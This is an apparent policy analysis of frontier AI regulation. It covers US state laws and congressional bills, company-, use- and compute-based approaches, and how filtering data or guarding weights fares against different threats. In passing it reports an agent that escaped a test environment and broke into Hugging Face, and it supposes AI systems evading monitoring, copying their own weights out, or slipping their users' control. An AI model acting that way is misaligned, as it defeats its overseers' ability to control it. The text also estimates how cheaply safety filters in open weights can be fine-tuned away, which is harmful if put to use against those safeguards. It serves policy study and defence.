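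New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law follows California's closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

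These laws have a gap for stolen weights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that under the state laws, a "critical safety incident" involves actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A company that discovered a thief had copied its weights might therefore have nothing to report until somebody used them to cause such harm, and by then the weights could have spread widely.

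Kimi K3 is probably outside California's and New York's laws altogether, since its estimated training compute is about a tenth of their threshold.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

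The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced the original version in July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it without him. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the July version, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision drops that provision and sets no binding federal safety standards.

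The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets thresholds for both the model and the company. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its developer is "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, and larger developers would have additional duties. Very large developers would also need an assessment by a licensed independent organization. Because both revenue and spending must be high, a lab with billions from investors and no product would avoid the heavier duties.

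The July text handles weights better than the state laws do. Any theft of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one got hurt. Releasing an existing model's weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report on its risks. But officials could only raise the compute threshold, not lower it, even though they would have to take better training methods into account. They therefore couldn't extend the rules to a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

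Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration then approved a broad launch, according to a July 8 Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. Approval before release suits open weights well because nobody can undo their release, but it doesn't help with a model that a company only uses internally.

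The SAFE AI Act would go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the forthcoming bill, which comes from two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jacobs complains that at present "the companies write their own rules." Under the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

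The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most measures would take 18 months to start. By then, if methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, developers would need only about a fifth of today's computing to get the same result. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

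| Law or bill | What brings a developer under it | What the main duties concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Documents about the model and its data |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | The model's risks and security |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The company's safety framework |
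| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties based on revenue and spending | The company's framework and outside checks on it |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Permission to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Using or releasing a frontier model | Government tests, liability and the pace of development |

### Regulating the company

Dean W. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the company is a better trigger for regulation than the model. A law could apply to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a threshold wouldn't depend on how much computing went into a particular model, and it would exempt universities and small start-ups.

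They also argue that many risks come from things a company does outside any one model. It may use an unreleased model for its own research, protect its training methods badly or ignore employees' warnings. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's overall risk management as well as its individual loans. The agent that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face is a good example for AI, because no rule about publishing weights would have applied to it.

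A cheap but dangerous model is the obvious problem for this approach. DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the company spent far more in total than it did on its famously cheap training run. The harder case is somebody who downloads a finished model and changes it. A separate draft statute by Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the new version.

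This gives the duty to the person who changed the model, which seems fair. But Lukosiute spent about $760 to restore some of Evo 2's missing ability, and a law with a $1 billion spending threshold would never apply to someone who spent so little. If the threshold didn't apply to people who modify models, the law would cover thousands of hobbyists, and regulators would have no practical way to find most of them.

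Company regulation can still do a lot before a model is released. A regulator could require the company to train the model for harmful purposes and see how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The company would be responsible for its decision to publish, including for modifications it should have expected. After the release, the company could warn people about problems and stop offering the model, but it couldn't change anyone else's copy.

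### Regulating the use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that "AI safety is not a model property." Their main example is a phishing email, which is meant to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. The text may be no different from an ordinary business message. The harm comes from the link and from who receives the email, and a model that only writes the text has no information about either. Models made to refuse every such request would be useless for ordinary office work.

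Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. These work whether the attacker used Kimi K3, a closed model or no AI at all. Similarly, a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus without knowing how the customer designed the sequence.

Regulating use is the only one of the three approaches that makes clear who carries the duty after a download, because the duty falls on whoever uses the model. That works for a hospital or a bank, which regulators can find and which has a reputation to protect. Criminals are already breaking the law, so another rule about use adds little unless it helps somebody stop or catch them. If the harm is an epidemic, punishing the user afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it.

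The phishing argument has also become weaker since 2024, because it depends on the model having information about only a small part of what the user is doing. An agent that breaks into a company's network has information about nearly the whole attack, including the target, the stolen passwords and the files it copies. This makes safeguards inside the model more useful for recognizing attacks than they were, but anyone with the weights can remove them. The attacker may also need less from other people. Making a virus still requires getting DNA and using a laboratory, while hacking a badly defended company may require only the model and a rented server.

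### What people add to the weights

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does apply to a model's abilities, which its weights don't completely determine either. People usually run a model inside agent software, which sends it a task, then carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results until the task is done. The software can give the model a web browser, a place to keep notes or other copies of the model to work with. A user can also use more computing power by letting the model reason for longer or try again.

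In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, including tool use, better prompts and agent software. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. The techniques usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶, California's threshold.

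Repeated attempts are even simpler, since they need no new software. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Kimi K3 completed the government testers' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. They would cost between about $1,000 and $1,900 in total at $46 to $85 each, AISI's estimates for two other models. Even if the chance per attempt is only 1%, which is close to the lowest value consistent with the test, 230 attempts would give the same 90% chance for less than $20,000. Real attempts on the same network wouldn't be fully independent, and a competent defender would notice some of them. But the weights stay the same however many attempts are made, so a rule that classifies K3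 by its weights wouldn't distinguish a single attempt from hundreds.

Regulators have partly allowed for the effect of the tools, computing power and other software used with a model. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to test models with the kinds of tools and run-time computing power a realistic attacker would use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes harm a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "materially" contributed to it.

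Neither approach can account for software that somebody writes a year after the weights are released. Regulating the agent software directly would be difficult too, because the same program that runs a hacking agent can run a coding assistant, and programmers can write a basic version in an afternoon. The developer of a closed model can test it again when better agent software appears and change its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the test, but can't do much about the result.

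### Regulating compute

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that governments should focus particularly on computing power because it is physical. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A government can also count chips and restrict who buys them. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones. Governments could therefore require companies to report large training runs, or require cloud providers to check who their biggest customers are.

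Sastry and colleagues want governments to use computing hardware to see who is building large models and, if necessary, to stop them. SB 53, by contrast, uses a training compute threshold to decide which developers must write a framework, but it doesn't control anybody's chips.

Control over hardware also remains useful after the weights have been downloaded. K3 needs 64 or more chips, which most people would have to rent. A cloud provider could check the identity of anyone renting that many, and could cut off a customer who was running thousands of copies of an agent. The duty would fall on a company that regulators can find, even if they can't find the person who modified the weights.

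But this works only for large-scale use. Twenty-two attempts at a network attack for under $2,000 would look like any other small customer's business, and a provider could tell the difference only by inspecting what the customer was doing. Compressed versions of a model also need less hardware. The problem is worst for biological models. Maiwald and colleagues undid the filter on their largest protein model with less than $80 of computing. Sastry and colleagues accept that a small specialized model could be dangerous, but they still want compute controls to exclude small-scale computing, because monitoring it would intrude on a huge number of people who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

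## Where do the arguments for data, weights and secrecy contradict one another?

Compute controls that exempt small users would miss a lone attacker, but they could still slow a government that needed a large cluster. The arguments about data, weights and training methods also depend on the threat. Biosecurity researchers who want to filter data worry a lot about a person or small group with little money who wants help with one harmful project. Aschenbrenner worried about a rival state that wants to build its own advanced models. Others worry about an AI system that acts against its developer, for example by evading monitoring or copying its own weights to an outside server.

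### Three threats and four artifacts

| Threat | Controlling data | Controlling weights | Controlling architecture code | Controlling training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone misuser | Useful if the knowledge is specialized and hard to find elsewhere | Very useful before release, useless after it | Useless, because good code is free | Of little use, except for cheap ways to improve a downloaded model |
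| A rival state | Of little use, since a state can collect its own data | Useful for a while, until the model is out of date | Almost useless | Useful if the state couldn't soon find the methods itself |
| An AI system acting against its developer | Possibly useful, if the model never reads about how people monitor it | Useful, because the developer can still switch the model off | Useless | Mixed, since secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the model |

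Filtering training data is most useful against a lone misuser. Someone without expertise may not know which papers are missing from a model's training data, whereas a state can hire virologists who have read them. Keeping methods secret works best against a rival state, because a better pretraining method is of little use without a large cluster. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns mainly about China and wants companies to guard their weights as well as their methods.

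Limits on weights help somewhat against all three threats. They are also the only one of these controls that does much about an AI system acting against its developer, because they help ensure that someone can switch it off. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that losing control of a system built on an open model would be at least as serious as losing control of one inside a company, and far harder to deal with. But guarding the weights isn't enough on its own, because an agent like the one that broke into Hugging Face can do damage over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

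Data filtering might help here too. O'Brien (2026) has been studying how much information popular training datasets contain about the methods people use to test and control AI systems, and hopes to see how a model behaves when trained without that information. The work was at an early stage when he described it, so this entry in the table is mostly speculative.

### The five tests

| Test | Training data | Weights | Architecture code | Training methods |
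|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Probably for some biology, much less for hacking | For anyone who can't train a model | Yes, but any good design will do | No, but they make training cheaper |
| Substitution | A document in the prompt | Another open model | Published code | More computing, or independent discovery |
| Containment | Good for new laboratory data, none for web text | Fairly good until release | Poor | Difficult |
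| Recall | None | None | None | None, but most methods lose their value |
| Harmless use | Possible with vetted access and some delay | Mostly possible through an API | Badly affected | Possible inside the company, not outside it |

Architecture code does so badly on these tests that hardly anyone proposes controlling it alone, although China's draft export rules cover it along with everything else. The other artifacts each do well on some tests and badly on others.

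*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues for making data the main object of rules, because small models with good datasets can perform as well as larger ones, and rules aimed at the largest models miss them. The argument is strong for biological models, but controlling data works only if its owner can keep it from others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes weights as "excludable until leaked", but says that owners' ability to exclude others from training data varies. For example, a laboratory can keep new measurements private, which isn't possible for data already on the public web.

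Nobody can recall a leaked artifact, but the leak does lasting damage only if the artifact stays useful. A training method loses much of its value once competitors catch up. A measurement of how easily a virus spreads stays true, so a leak in 2026 could still help someone in 2040. The weights of GPT-4 would help a rival state little now, but a criminal can keep using an old model to break into company networks for as long as companies defend them badly.

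Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. A company that wants to protect its methods therefore has to protect its weights too, though not necessarily equally well. In their example, a company guards its weights at the fourth of RAND's five levels and its methods only at the second, because it expects thieves to go after the weights.

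### Can a filter make a model safe to release?

Supporters of data filtering say it can make open weights safe enough to publish, but people who want limits on release assume that no safeguard will last once strangers have the weights. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that how openly a developer may release a model should depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks.

The two sides accept much of the same evidence but disagree about how hard it is to undo a safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer. It accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the process onerous. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but it is unclear to Casper and colleagues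 how hard it would be to find the data. A data filter could make release a good deal safer if the data is hard to find, but would otherwise delay an attacker by only an afternoon.

Developers rarely publish the tests that would settle this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting data for safety, in a few cases in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a test of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Developers may have done more than they reported, but an outsider deciding whether to trust a filter has very little evidence.

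A gradual release could satisfy both sides for a while. Casper and colleagues discuss a split model, in which users get most of the layers and the developer keeps the rest on its server. The developer can then see how people use the model before publishing all of it. However, the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model, and in small models an attacker can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back. Moonshot AI took a much simpler approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering it as a hosted service for less than two weeks before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, the disagreement about filtering is the same as before.

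### General ability as a benefit and as a danger

A good data filter removes one subject and leaves the model as capable as possible at everything else. O'Brien and colleagues counted it as a success that their filtered models kept their general knowledge. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's worry would say that the filter left the dangerous abilities in place, because a rival state wants a model that can write code, plan and do research, and can get knowledge of virology elsewhere.

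Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Someone worried about criminals would care more about how much hacking ability the filter prevented. An American official worried about China would be alarmed by the coding score, which even a perfect filter for hacking would hardly have changed.

Both could be right if developers can separate dangerous knowledge from general ability. Casper and colleagues consider it unsettled whether they can, especially for hacking, and ask whether a model might develop a dangerous ability from text that every filter would approve.

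Giving a model a browser may not make up for everything it never learned. Human experts search the web for answers in their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that has never read any virology would be worse at finding the right paper and at noticing when a paper is wrong. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would be very useful, because EleutherAI's questions came with the right text already in the prompt and so didn't test whether a model could find it.

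Developers could also build narrow models instead of general ones. O'Brien's forum page quotes Sarah Edwards, a British MP, who asked at a hearing in October 2026 why models need training "on everything in the world" when the public sector might use them for very specific tasks. A model that only sorts benefit claims would worry neither side. But customers pay for general ability, so a company would give up a lot of money by selling only narrow models. Narrow models aren't necessarily safe either, since one that only designs proteins could still be dangerous.

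### Disclosing data and withholding it

The EU makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and the Open Source Initiative asks for enough information to build a substantially equivalent system. But Bloomfield and colleagues want archives to restrict some of the most informative data on viruses. A developer who trains on such data can't fully meet the demands for both disclosure and secrecy.

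Developers could avoid much of this conflict by describing the data without publishing it. A statement that a model's training data contained no viruses that infect animals or plants would help a biosecurity inspector but be of little use to an attacker. If the Biosecurity Data Levels became law, restricted virus data would presumably also fall under the Open Source Initiative's exception for material that developers may not legally share.

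Deciding how much detail to publish is harder. The more exactly a developer documents a filter, the better other people can check it, but a complete list of the removed documents would also help someone restore the knowledge to the model. The list does little harm if the documents are in an archive that doesn't release them, but if anyone can download them, it saves an attacker much of the work of finding the right ones.

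Outsiders also need a way to check whether the description is true. Casper and colleagues discuss proof-of-training methods, which use cryptography to show that a developer followed a particular process, such as leaving out certain data, while keeping the details private. These methods would suit both sides if they worked at full scale. At present they would take too much computing for a large model, and Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful for safety only in niche applications. The proof would also show only that the data were left out, and a model can sometimes learn the same thing from other data. For now, an inspector would have to examine the dataset in confidence.

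### Safety methods as secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count know-how that improves any "other desirable features" of an AI system as an algorithmic insight, and those features surely include resistance to fine-tuning. A company that kept all its algorithmic insights secret would therefore withhold its best methods for filtering data and resisting tampering, which developers of open-weight models need most.

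Secrecy would also prevent the outside checks that tamper-resistant training methods need. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, but other researchers' attacks have broken some of them. Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about their research, methods and evaluations, as well as their weights.

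In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom suggested that openness about safety measures was plausibly good, but that openness about source code and science could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. In a very close race, a developer may be unable to win while using any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. By this reasoning, a company should publish its filter and keep its pretraining recipe secret. RAND's framework would allow this, because it lets each company choose what to protect.

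The division is less clear for tools that can help both developers and attackers. A classifier that finds dangerous biology papers so that a developer can remove them can also find them for someone who wants to train on them. The documents that EleutherAI's classifier picked out restored less of the missing knowledge than papers chosen by experts did. Publishing the classifier therefore probably helped attackers only a little, but a better one would help them more.

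### Does better security make racing more rewarding?

People who disagree about filtering and open weights can often agree that AI companies should guard their unreleased models better. Peter Jordan questions even this in a forum post, *Hot Take*, by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few people would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. Each improvement in security moves the world slightly toward the second extreme.

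*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* applies the same idea to states and adds the loser's side. Coming second isn't so bad if you can steal the winner's weights. Suppose being the only state with the most advanced AI is worth W, being shut out is worth L, and a theft would leave both states equally well off. If the chance of theft is p, the reward for coming first instead of second is

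(1 − p) × (W − L)

Cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 50% would make this reward five times as large. The post presents this as one plausible effect of security and doesn't claim that security is harmful overall.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about cyberattacks in general. A leading country will find it harder to rush ahead and gain a big advantage if rivals can attack its AI projects. But its AI companies might use AI to improve their defenses until the attacks no longer work.

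Jordan raises a good objection to his own argument. He thought states could almost certainly already steal models from the three biggest AI companies. If the risk of theft discouraged investment, investors should have stayed away, but OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Bostrom's paper suggests an answer in its discussion of why companies pay for research that others can copy. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. The inventor may also own something that the invention makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a better way to reach its own ore. AI companies have customers and data centers, which a thief can't copy along with the weights. If the risk of theft has discouraged so little investment, removing it may not encourage much more.

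The main reply to Jordan is that the pressure to race depends on how close the competitors are as well as on the size of the prize. Suppose a company is a year ahead and plans to spend six months of its lead testing a model before using it to build a stronger one. If a competitor steals the model, most of the lead is gone, and the company may decide it no longer has time for the tests. A competitor with less computing power would still progress more slowly, but the company might not know how much more slowly and would probably assume the worst.

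However, security can make this uncertainty worse, and this is the part of Jordan's case that holds up best. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Good security prevents spying, which is a crude way to learn what a rival has. Inspections or shared test results could provide this information without giving anyone the weights, but a rival would have to believe that the model it was seeing was the company's best.

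Jordan leaves misuse out of his argument, and he accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. A person acting alone who steals a model to misuse it isn't competing to build AGI, so guarding the weights against that person doesn't encourage a race.

### One invented model

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight language model called Larch, along with a detailed technical report. Larch has 300 billion parameters, all active, and the company trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company removed only virology papers and viral sequences from the training data, and did so at every stage. On general tests, Larch does nearly as well as the best closed models.

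A supporter of filtering would be comfortable with this release. They would be right if a novice using Larch gets hardly any further with a dangerous virus than one using a search engine, even when Larch can search too. The company could check by training a second version with the virology left in and giving both versions the same browser and the same harmless practice project. But few companies would want to pay for a second training run.

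The supporter also needs the virology to be hard to put back, which depends on how the attack scales. EleutherAI fine-tuned its small models on 300 million tokens, which restored part of the missing knowledge. On Larch, the same number of tokens would take about 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations. At roughly the computing price in the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, that would cost about $1,800. But if the attack has to grow with the original training data, it would take about 6 billion tokens and cost about $36,000. The attacker would also need the equivalent of 600,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or have to train repeatedly on a smaller set. Nobody has published this experiment on a model as large as Larch.

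Someone who wants limits on release would say the company should have kept the weights private. They are right if the cheaper attack works, or if the harm comes from a subject the company didn't filter. Larch can still write code that exploits software flaws, for example. They are also right if agents built on Larch start to evade their users' control, because the company can't shut down other people's copies. But if an equally capable open model with its virology knowledge intact is already available, neither keeping Larch's weights private nor filtering its data would do much to prevent misuse, because an attacker would download the other model.

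Someone worried about a rival state would care little about the virology and would mainly want to know whether Larch can do useful AI research and what the technical report reveals. Suppose it reveals a method that halves the computing needed for training. Publishing the method makes little difference if the rival would have found it within two months, but if the rival would have needed two years, it can now spend those two years training models with half the computing.

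These facts are mostly independent, so all three people could be right about Larch. The filter could stop nearly every novice, a skilled team could undo it for a few thousand dollars, and a rival state could ignore the virology and copy the training method.
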